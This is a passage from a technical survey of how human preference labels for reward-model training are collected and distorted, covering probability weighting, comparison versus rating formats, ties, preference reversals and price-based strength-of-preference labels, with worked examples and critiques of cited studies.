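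Students who drew the balls overweighted rare outcomes less than those who read the description, but the bias did not reverse. The typical pattern, too much weight on small chances and too little on large ones, appeared in 51% of the readers and 42% of the samplers. Sampling made no difference around the middle of the scale, where 38 of 45 readers and 36 of 43 samplers underweighted a 50% chance of the better prize. Full sampling therefore reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The rarest outcome in the experiment was one ball in 20, whereas a full sample of the robot's trips would take 100 recordings, or nearly 17 minutes per label at ten seconds each.

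Letting raters decide how much to watch adds a further problem. In the laboratory study reported in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, Kopsacheilis (2017) gave some participants a table that recorded their earlier draws. For these participants, the most noticeable cue for how much to sample was the number of entries the table could hold, which has nothing to do with the risk.

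For accidents rarer than a few per cent, giving raters a stated probability is better than showing them a handful of recorded trips. Raters who read "1 in 100" will probably overreact, but the developer can predict the direction of that error and may be able to measure it. If they watch 20 trips instead, they may overreact or underreact, depending on which 20 they happen to see. To state a probability, the developer must first know the true rate, and measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 test runs.

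### Leaving the probabilities to the planner

A developer can stop probability weighting from affecting raters' answers by asking about outcomes as things that have already happened: the parcel came on time, the parcel came late, the robot hit someone. The planner then multiplies the value of each outcome by its measured frequency. If better sensors cut the collision rate from 1% to 0.1%, the developer updates that number and can keep all the labels.

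Asking raters to judge sure outcomes keeps both their misjudgement of rare accidents and their caution about such accidents out of the labels. It therefore suits a developer who has already decided that the system should weight probabilities linearly.

Asking raters to compare sure outcomes also loses the scale of their preferences, because the order of the outcomes isn't enough to choose between lotteries. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same whether the win is worth 11 or 9, but the risky action is better on average at 11 and the safe one is better at 9.

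In practice raters make errors, and Bradley-Terry gets its scale from how often they do. When the outcomes are far apart, raters make too few errors to set the scale. Almost everyone prefers a late parcel to an injured pedestrian, for example, so the fitted gap depends more on when training stops than on the raters' answers. The size of that gap has to come from other evidence, such as direct questions about strength of preference, a few lottery questions, or an outside figure such as the compensation an insurer pays.

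### When uncertain decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue for having raters judge risky outcomes instead. They prove that an observer can learn someone's priorities from decisions under uncertainty but not from decisions where the right answer is obvious.

In one example, an official decides whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, no official would order quarantine, so an observer learns nothing from the decision about how that official trades off freedom of movement against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities will decide differently.

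Let a needless quarantine cost c and a missed case cost 1 − c, and let q be the probability that the traveller is ill. Quarantine has the lower expected cost when q is at least c. An official for whom a missed case is nine times as bad has c = 0.1, and quarantines everyone whose risk is 10% or more. An observer who knows each traveller's risk only has to find where the decisions switch. To locate c within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

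ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how densely the cases cluster around the switching point. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d = 1, and 74 decisions locate c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is certain, d is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

The negative half of this result doesn't depend on expected utility. Someone who weights probabilities also treats 0% as 0 and 100% as 1, so obvious decisions reveal nothing about their trade-off either. The positive half does depend on it. An official who weights probabilities orders quarantine when w(q) × (1 − c) is at least w(1 − q) × c. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve, this simplifies to

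q / (1 − q) ≥ (c / (1 − c))^(1/g)

With c = 0.1 and their exponent for losses, g = 0.69, the official quarantines from a risk of about 4%. The observer concludes that a missed case is 24 times as bad as a needless quarantine, when the official thinks it is nine times as bad. (If the two mistakes are equally bad, the distortions cancel and the estimate is right.)

More observations won't expose the error, because the official still switches at a single threshold, as an expected-utility maximiser with c = 0.04 would. Laidlaw and Russell extend their proof to some imperfect decision makers, but only to those who ignore some information and use the rest optimally, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. To detect weighting, the observer has to change the stakes. If the cost of a needless quarantine doubles, the odds of illness at which an expected-utility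 maximiser switches also double, while the official's rise by a factor of about 2.7.

The theorem also assumes that the observer and the decision maker both know the true probabilities, a condition labelling projects will find hard to meet. If an official overestimates every risk, the observer will again misread the official's priorities. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the true probabilities are rarely known in practice, and they leave prospect theory to future work. Their result is a good reason to include some risky questions when the scale matters, but it doesn't justify interpreting the answers as if raters maximised expected utility.

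### Recordings that stop too early

Developers often ask raters to compare trajectory segments, which are short recordings of a robot's or game character's behaviour. A segment can contain a gamble even though everything in it has already happened, because it may stop just before the important event. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and the other has just escaped from the wall with a scrape. If only the events inside the segment count, the first car did better because it has no damage so far.

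That is how the standard model scores segments. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to partial return, the sum of the rewards earned within each segment. Knox and colleagues propose to replace partial return with regret, which measures how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end))

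where V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on. Say the first car starts at a value of 10, loses nothing yet, and ends at −40 with the crash unavoidable. Its regret is 50. The second car starts at 9, pays 1 for the scrape and ends at 10, so its regret is zero. Raters who follow the regret model prefer the second car.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people by recruiting raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and teaching them to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface. Each rater then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Removing people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep left 1,812 preferences from 50 raters.

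| Model | Average penalty on held-out labels | Typical probability given to the rater's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the penalty back into a probability. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. More direct evidence that raters look ahead comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where raters tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position. Rewards learned from roughly 18 to 90 labels produced near-optimal driving more often under the regret model, but both models did well with several hundred labels or more.

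The van's moves had no random results, so the experiment shows that raters think about consequences but not how they weigh uncertain ones. The full regret model is demanding when results are random, because it implies that a rater gives the same score to two runs of the same decision even if only one ends in a collision. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based labels, unlike labels on realised outcomes, are enough to identify the best behaviour, but their proof defines good decisions by expected reward. A rater who gives a 1% chance of collision a weight of 0.088 will judge the fast route to be a worse decision than it is, and this error enters the reward as before.

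A developer can avoid much of the problem by showing raters complete runs, so that they don't have to guess how a run ends. Knox and colleagues note that the two models make identical predictions if results are predictable and both segments start from the same point and run to the end of the task. For a coding agent, the recording would show the final state of the files, or at least whether the tests passed. Where complete runs are too long, the developer has to decide which model raters should follow, and may need to train them to follow it.

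### Answers the rater cannot check

In text labelling, the hidden gamble is usually whether an answer is true, as in the first section's choice between a cautious and a bold tax answer. An answer's phrasing affects how likely the rater thinks it is to be true.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how strongly the phrasing of an AI system's answer affects whether people rely on it. The 25 participants saw hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of the system's answer, and decided whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements just as often. When the opening was hedged, about 90% chose to look the answer up. Adding a hedge therefore turns an answer that looks close to a sure outcome into a lottery.

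Probability weighting would make raters undervalue hedged answers. If a rater reads a hedge as an 80% chance that the answer is right, the gains curve gives that chance a weight of 0.61, so the answer loses 39% of its value instead of a fair 20%. An equally doubtful answer without the hedge loses almost nothing. In four public preference datasets examined in the same paper, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, as expected. They also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones.

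The lean against hedged answers is small, and raters may have learned that such answers are worse. When the researchers tested language models on multiple-choice questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with expressions of certainty 53%. One of the preference datasets is also synthetic, so not all the labels come from humans. The datasets show a penalty for hedging that a reward model can enlarge, but they don't show that raters overweight the chance of error. One open reward model trained on these datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. If that gap is read as a Bradley-Terry difference, a plain opening wins more than 99% of the time.

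The obvious remedy is to check whether the answer is true before anyone judges it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking and expert labels to guard against fluent but wrong answers. Ordinary raters are only moderately good at checking facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to use web searches to verify 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Individual ratings matched those of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five or six workers raised this to 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker reached 87.7%.

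People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and the researchers tested several ways of helping them.

| Help shown to the rater | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly below unaided raters |

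Only the quoted evidence raised accuracy overall. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to follow the verdict, even when it was wrong. The evidence no longer helped once raters had more practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing these practised raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

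Even practised raters are therefore left with doubt, and a rater who is 80% sure of an answer still faces a gamble. It is better to have fact-checkers estimate the chance that the answer is right, and a different rater say how good it would be if right and how bad if wrong. For the tax question from the first section, this design ranks the bold answer above the cautious one, although a rater facing the gamble herself would choose the cautious one. The design needs a common scale for right and wrong answers, just as the robot needs one for late parcels and collisions. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy on facts, not preferences, so their results support the fact-checking half of the design but do not test the other half.

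## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and other answer formats

A rater who has read two answers can pick the better one, say how much better it is, score each one, or accept one and reject the other. Developers often convert one kind of label into another, for example by treating the answer with the higher score as the winner of a comparison. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), RLHF implicitly assumes that preference judgements don't depend on the method of asking. People's choices between bets badly violate this assumption. There is also evidence that judgements of AI answers violate it, but that evidence is weaker than its best-known figure suggests.

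### What each format records

| Format | What the rater does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks A or B | A winner for every pair |
| Choice with a tie or "cannot say" | Picks A, B or neither | Winners, plus pairs without one |
| Graded preference | Picks A or B and says by how much | A winner and a rough size |
| Separate ratings | Scores each answer, say from 1 to 7 | One number per answer |
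| Accept or reject | Gives one answer a thumbs up or down | Whether the answer met the rater's own standard |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | A winner for every pair in the set |

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep ratings only as extra information. Chat products also collect thumbs up or down, and image generators record which of several pictures a user selects. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, but all six come from one person in one sitting, so they aren't independent observations.

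*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that labelling guidelines typically exclude ties, which probably makes the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model more closely. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA excluded ties to encourage raters to look for small differences instead of staying neutral.

When raters can't mark a tie, the developer can't tell their guesses from their preferences. Suppose raters see that answer A is better 60% of the time and see no difference the other 40%. If they have to guess in those cases, A gets 80% of the labels, and the Bradley-Terry gap is ln 4, or about 1.4. A group in which 80% really prefer A and 20% prefer B would produce the same labels. Survey researchers call an answer with no preference behind it a non-attitude. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses simulated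 labels to argue that removing the tie option makes the reward model misjudge strength of preference.

Ties are most common where the choice is hardest. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two AI models. Among pairs of models with nearly equal records, the median share of ties was 21.1%. Dropping ties makes the better model's lead look larger. If A gets 45 votes, B gets 35 and 20 people call it a tie, A leads by 10% of all votes but by 12.5% of those that remain. *Compare without Despair* (2024) found that the result for such close pairs can also depend on which sample of each model's answers the raters see.

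A "cannot say" option should be separate from a "both bad" option. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) combines them in its labelling scheme, which offers A, B, tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". With a combined option, the developer can't tell whether the rater found both answers wrong, which is useful information about the model, or couldn't follow them, in which case someone else should label them.

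### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Converting ratings into comparisons is safe only if people rank things the same way in both tasks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often rank bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. The researchers offered people a safer bet, with a good chance of a modest prize, and a riskier one, with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern economists call preference reversal. The opposite combination was rare.

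There are three possible explanations when people put a higher price on the riskier of two bets but choose the safer one. Their preferences may run in a circle, so that they prefer the riskier bet to £10, £10 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. Their answers may contain a lot of random error. Or they may think differently when pricing than when choosing, because a question about money draws their attention to the prize, while a choice draws it to the chance of winning.

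*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. The riskier bet gave a 25% chance of £50 and the safer one an 80% chance of £12. Each of 184 people chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and a range of sure amounts, four times per amount. The researchers used these choices to estimate the sure amount at which a person would take the bet half the time. In a separate task, participants stated each bet's value directly by moving a slider, again four times.

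| Source of the values | Riskier bet, average | Safer bet, average | People who valued the riskier bet more | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices against sure amounts | £6.55 | £8.18 | 46 | 12 | 1 |
| Direct statements | £18.32 | £8.87 | 156 | 117 | 1 |

Reversals almost disappeared when the researchers inferred values from choices, so circular preferences can't be the main cause. Random error can't be the main cause either, because the researchers used the median of each person's four stated values, which should remove most of it. The reversals were also too large to be slips. Eighty-five people valued the riskier bet at more than £12, the most that the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times.

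Both tasks gave orderly answers. People who stated a high value for one risky bet usually did the same for a similar one (rank correlation 0.92). But the value someone stated for a bet was only weakly correlated with the value implied by their own choices, at 0.17 for the riskier bet and 0.31 for the safer one. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that the two tasks seem to trigger different mental processes, but they don't claim that choices reveal the true preference.

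A developer who converted the stated values into comparisons would record the riskier bet as the winner for 85% of these people, although they chose the safer one 80% of the time. Repeating the ratings wouldn't fix this. If the numbers have to agree with choices, it would be better to infer them from choices, as Loomes and Pogrebna did.

Ratings of AI answers don't involve money or stated probabilities, so we can infer little about them from the size of preference reversals in experiments with bets. Some economists also argue that the payment rule in those experiments can produce reversals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies preference reversal to labelling only by analogy. To find out whether raters of text behave like people pricing bets, researchers have to collect both comparisons and ratings of the same answers.

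### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They had people score each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and separately had people compare the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The ranking implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparison in 59.4% of 500 pairs.

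| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% |
| A winner in one format, equal in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format, and opposite winners are much rarer. The 59.4% figure also needs a baseline, since two people using the same format disagree as well. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format seems to cause about as much disagreement as changing the rater. The two agreement figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote. Still, the 59.4% alone doesn't show that people rate and compare by different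 standards.

The raters' explanations are more suggestive. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and called the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The researchers also tested whether the format matters for training. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against answers from an older OpenAI model, once with comparisons and once with ratings.

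| How people judged the picks | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in win rate over an untrained random pick. A developer who evaluates with comparisons would conclude that comparison labels are twice as useful, while one who evaluates with ratings would see no real difference. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as each format favouring models trained on the same format. Their numbers support this only for comparisons. With 553 instructions, the 5.9-point gap in the first row is about two standard errors, and the 0.7-point gap in the second is well within chance.

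Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement between formats. Their raters saw both answers at once, scored each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose one of six graded preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. The correlation is high partly because the same people gave both labels in one task and could keep them consistent. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and excluded pairs where those three were far apart.

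Even so, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale can give a good answer and a slightly better one the same score, and converting the ratings into comparisons cannot recover the difference. Wang and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry models trained poorly on converted ratings in early experiments, though they give no figures.

When each format was used directly, the formats did about equally well on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher.

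| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by graded preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Discarding the size of the preference lowered RewardBench scores more than choosing one format over the other did, and using both formats gave the best result. But RewardBench measures only whether a model puts two answers in the right order, not whether the gaps between rewards are the right size.

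Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, favour comparisons for ordering items and ratings for setting the scale. They had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts judging each category of painting on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about 12 comparisons for every rating, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements.

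Comparisons alone did not determine the scale. Zhao and colleagues used two methods to turn comparisons into scores from 1 to 5, and the results differed by 0.28 points on average. When they fixed the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16. Combining the formats this way is sensible, but Loomes and Pogrebna's results are a reason for caution. Even when experts agree on ratings, the gaps between those ratings may differ from the gaps implied by their choices.

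Neither comparisons nor ratings solve the problem of answers that are nearly equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, collected 25 human labels per example in both formats. It reports that reward models and AI judges matched people less well on answers of similar quality, whether people had rated or compared them.

### Judging answers side by side or alone

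Bansal and colleagues' raters saw one answer when scoring and two when comparing, so the disagreement between scores and comparisons could come from the type of response or from what was on the screen. Psychologists call judging one item at a time separate evaluation, and judging items side by side joint evaluation. People can judge some qualities only when they have something to compare them with.

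Suppose one answer lists twelve drug interactions but has two typos, and another lists six with no typos. A rater who sees only one answer may not know whether six interactions is a lot, but will notice typos, so the shorter answer may score higher when the two are rated separately. A rater who sees both side by side will notice that the shorter answer leaves out six interactions, and will prefer the longer one.

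Joint evaluation is better here because the missing interactions matter to the user, even if the user wouldn't notice them. In other cases it exaggerates small differences. A slightly warmer greeting can decide a comparison between two otherwise identical answers, although someone who saw only the other answer wouldn't miss it. Users normally see a single answer, so separate ratings are closer to their experience, but comparisons are better at revealing differences they can't detect.

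Wang and colleagues found a close match when raters saw both answers, which suggests that joint evaluation explains part of the difference between the two studies. This isn't proof, because the studies also differed in their raters and their ways of combining labels. A direct test would collect ratings of each answer shown alone and of the same answers shown together.

Research on AI judges shows how comparisons might go wrong. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), language models that compared answers were more easily swayed by assertive, wordy or flattering ones than models that scored each answer separately. When comparing, models also rarely declared a tie between answers of equal quality. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) likewise found that comparing can amplify AI judges' biases. People may not make the same mistakes, but these results are a reason not to treat the higher agreement among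 Zhao and colleagues' experts as proof of better judgement, since a shared bias can also produce agreement.

### Adding a third answer

When raters rank several answers or pick the best one, the other answers in the set can change how they judge a given pair. The standard model for such choices, an extension of Bradley-Terry, instead assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other answers are available.

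Near-copies are enough to break this assumption. Suppose half of all users prefer a rhyming poem and half prefer a joke. If the developer adds a second, almost identical joke, the users who prefer the joke split their votes between the two versions. The poem now gets 50% of the votes and each joke gets 25%, so the model assigns the poem a reward 0.69 higher than either joke, even though the poem and the joke are equally popular. Assistants often produce near-copies when they answer the same prompt several times, so developers who let raters pick from a set should remove them first.

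Two other effects are better known from consumer research. *DeepHalo* (2026) defines both by how much the other options add to an option's value.

- In the decoy effect, a clearly worse option makes the option that beats it more attractive. Suppose a rater is torn between a short answer and a thorough one. Adding a third answer, just as long as the thorough one but with a mistake in it, gives the thorough answer an easy win over something and may tip the choice towards it.
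- In the compromise effect, extreme options make the middle one more attractive. An answer of 300 words may do better when the alternatives have 50 and 1,000 words than when the rater sees it with either one alone.

Researchers dispute the evidence for the decoy effect even in consumers. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Itamar Simonson's 1989 paper on the two effects and later work that challenges how robust and useful the decoy effect is.

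Direct tests with people who label AI answers are hard to find. The closest is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), which tested Jev, an AI model that chooses between options. It gave Jev banking queries to classify and then added one option. Jev's top choice changed in 5–6% of cases, or in 15% when the new option paraphrased an existing one. Adding an option similar to a wrong answer reduced support for that answer, as happened with the jokes. This is the opposite of a decoy effect. The same test would work with raters if some saw answers A and B while others saw A, B and C.

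Adding a third answer can change which answer training favours, even when every rater is perfectly consistent and ranks the original two as before. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports simulations in which RLHF favoured the majority's choice between two options, but switched to the other one when a third was available. This can happen if, for example, 60% of raters rank three answers B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. B beats R in 60% of comparisons, but R beats G every time, while B beats G only 60% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, R wins more comparisons in total, and Bradley-Terry gives it the highest reward.

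### When preferences depend on a reference point or run in a circle

In a comparison, the first answer a rater reads can become the reference point for the second. Suppose answer A is better than B by 3 units of accuracy, B is better than A by 2 units of warmth, and both units are equally valuable. A rater without loss aversion prefers A. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated for money, a rater whose reference point is A sees B as a gain of 2 and a loss of 6.75, and stays with A. A rater whose reference point is B sees A as a gain of 3 and a loss of 4.5, and stays with B.

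Showing each order to half the raters keeps either answer from benefiting overall, but the labels then split evenly and don't show that A is better. They would show it only if A's advantage were more than 2.25 times B's. It is not known whether people react this way to text. Wang and colleagues' raters leaned slightly the other way, preferring the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

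A developer can check whether order affects a rater's choice by showing them the same pair in both orders, with other work in between. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rater and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed. Rating each answer separately keeps the rater from using the other answer as a reference point, but they may use the previous answer they rated or their own expectations instead. Accept-or-reject labels depend most on expectations. If users get used to better assistants, they may reject an answer they accepted last year, and the developer will mistake this for a decline in quality.

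A rater's preferences can also run in a circle. A rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. Ratings and rankings can't record this, because both put the answers in a single order. Comparisons can, but only if the same rater judges all three pairs. Even then, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three answers equal rewards, as if the rater were indifferent between them.

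Circular preferences seem to be a smaller problem than the effect of the format, at least for bets. In two experiments, Loomes and Pogrebna found that 7–10% of participants made choices that conflicted with the values inferred from their other choices, and the conflicts were small. Some apparent circles also arise by chance. In their worked example, about 15 of 100 people whose underlying preferences are consistent but whose choices vary at random would produce a circle in a single round of three choices.

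| Format | Main reason to use it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Finds small differences | Guesses |
| Choice with a tie | Shows where raters are indifferent | Ties from raters who didn't look closely |
| Graded preference | Separates slight from large differences | Raters who use "much better" differently |
| Separate ratings | Matches how users see answers and gives a scale | Circles, and differences smaller than one step |
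| Accept or reject | Checks a minimum standard cheaply | Changes in what raters expect |
| Ranking | Yields many pairs quickly | Circles, and the influence of the other answers |

A graded comparison with a tie option is the best default for choosing between answers to the same prompt, because it records indifference and roughly how strong a preference is. Developers who also need scores they can compare across prompts can have the same raters score some of the answers individually in another session. If raters' comparisons and scores conflict more often than their repeated answers within either format do, developers should not convert one format into the other, and should evaluate the trained assistant in both.

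## Measuring how strongly a rater prefers one response

Ratings and graded comparisons show only roughly how much better one answer is than another. An answer rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1, so the ratings can't be used to work out whether one large improvement outweighs several small ones. Researchers have tried two finer measures that don't involve lotteries: how much money a rater would pay to get the better answer, and how quickly the rater chooses it. Using the payment amounts improved training in one small project with five labelers. Response times work well in simulations, but real labelling times for AI answers gave no useful signal.

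### Why a list of winners is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the assistant a person likes best from the winners of comparisons alone. The proof uses two people and two assistants. Suppose assistant 1 gives the right dose of a medicine but writes a clumsy poem, while assistant 2 gives a wrong dose but writes a good poem. Ann and Ben both prefer the right dose and the good poem, so they give identical labels no matter how many comparisons they make. But Ann cares more about the dose and would rather have assistant 1, while Ben cares more about the poem and would rather have assistant 2. Because their labels are the same, a training method must choose the same assistant for both, so it fails one of them.

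Suppose a developer knows how much a person would pay to move from any answer to any other, on every prompt. The same paper shows that if the developer fits a reward model to those amounts and then trains an assistant to maximise the average reward, the result is the person's favourite among the assistants the developer can build.

Both theorems assume that the person's preferences over assistants satisfy the independence axiom. The negative result holds even without this assumption, since Ann and Ben already satisfy the axiom and allowing preferences that violate it only makes the task harder. The positive result depends on the assumption. Suppose a hospital will use an assistant only if it gets both of two doses right. Correcting the first dose is worth nothing to the hospital while the second is wrong, but a lot once the second is right, so no single payment equals the value of the correction.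 Raters who weight probabilities cause the same problem, as in the earlier tax example.

### Putting a price on the better answer

In Whitfill and Slocum's protocol, a labeler sees a prompt with two answers, puts the preferred one on top, and types in the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the other. At any higher price, they would keep the money and take the worse answer. If w is the price for moving from answer B to answer A, training minimises

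(r(A) − r(B) − w)²

so that the gaps between rewards match the prices. One improvement priced at $5 then counts as much as five improvements priced at $1. The Bradley-Terry penalty keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, but this one rises again when the lead exceeds the price.

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, priced over 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and a public Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming a price made each label take 6–10% longer. Each training pair has a price from only one labeler. On a small separate set, agreement between labelers was about 67%. The dataset mixes amounts of money with relative values, for which labelers set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and judged other improvements against it.

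The prices separate very large differences from small ones. In a randomly chosen high-priced example (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. In a low-priced one (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly. Labelers can evidently make the easy distinction between a broken answer and a slightly less polished one.

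As a check on quality, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with DPO on the winners and another on the prices, then tested how well each predicted the prices of held-out pairs. The model trained on prices had a 55.92% lower squared error. They argue that the two models' errors would have been similar if the prices had added only noise, or if Bradley-Terry had already captured strength of preference.

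That argument overstates what the result shows, because only one of the models was trained to predict prices. That model would do better on the test even if prices contained no information about strength of preference. Suppose labelers name the same price every time, so that only the winner varies. In half the pairs they choose the better answer 95% of the time, and in the other half 60%. If the developer scales the prices to have the same spread as the Bradley-Terry gaps, as Whitfill and Slocum did, a model fitted to the prices has a squared error about 18% lower than a perfectly accurate Bradley-Terry model, because training on squared error moves predictions closer to zero when the winner is uncertain. The rest of the 55.92% could reflect strength of preference, but it could also reflect anything else that consistently raises prices, such as the length of the better answer.

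### What changes when an assistant learns from prices

In a more convincing experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to compare pairs of whole assistants that differed on only three prompts. The labelers chose between the answers to each prompt and priced them, then said which assistant they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred assistant in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labelers preferred the price-based method's choice in 32 of these, preferred DPO's choice in 4 and were indifferent in 12.

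This is the most direct evidence that prices add up across prompts. Its main weakness is that labelers who have just priced three improvements can add up those prices when asked about the whole assistant. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the effect.

Their second experiment used a reward model in place of human raters, with its exact reward gaps as labels. An assistant trained on these gaps got 50% more average reward than one trained with DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO assistant did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that strength labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. They base this on labels without errors, but the prices people give are much noisier.

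In the third experiment, they trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on the human labels.

| Measure | Trained on winners | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
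| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model gets better on substance and worse on style, as one would expect if prices direct training towards important improvements. But both models ranked only about half of the held-out pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also change a great deal with the drift penalty β, which is 0.1 in the table. At β = 0.01, the price-trained model ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At β = 0.25, both ranked 34% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The two models scored about the same on tests of factual knowledge and exam questions.

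### What a stated price can miss

Prices measure strength of preference only if every dollar is worth the same to the labeler, which Whitfill and Slocum assume throughout. Suppose a labeler imagines having $50 to spend and values money logarithmically, so each dollar she gives up matters more to her than the last. She would pay $1 to fix a typo, and she thinks correcting a dangerous dose is 100 times as valuable. But she has only $50, and she would pay at most about $43 for the correction. A model trained on her prices would rank fixing 44 typos above correcting the dose, although she would want at least 100 typos fixed to make up for leaving the dose wrong. Prices are therefore least accurate for the largest improvements, which are the ones a developer most needs to measure.

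Labelers also differ in how much they value a dollar. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by their standard deviation, which puts labelers on a common scale if they priced similar mixes of pairs. They justify this by proving that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing, which is true for one person's rewards. But when a developer pools labels from several people, each person's multiplier affects how much weight they get relative to the others.

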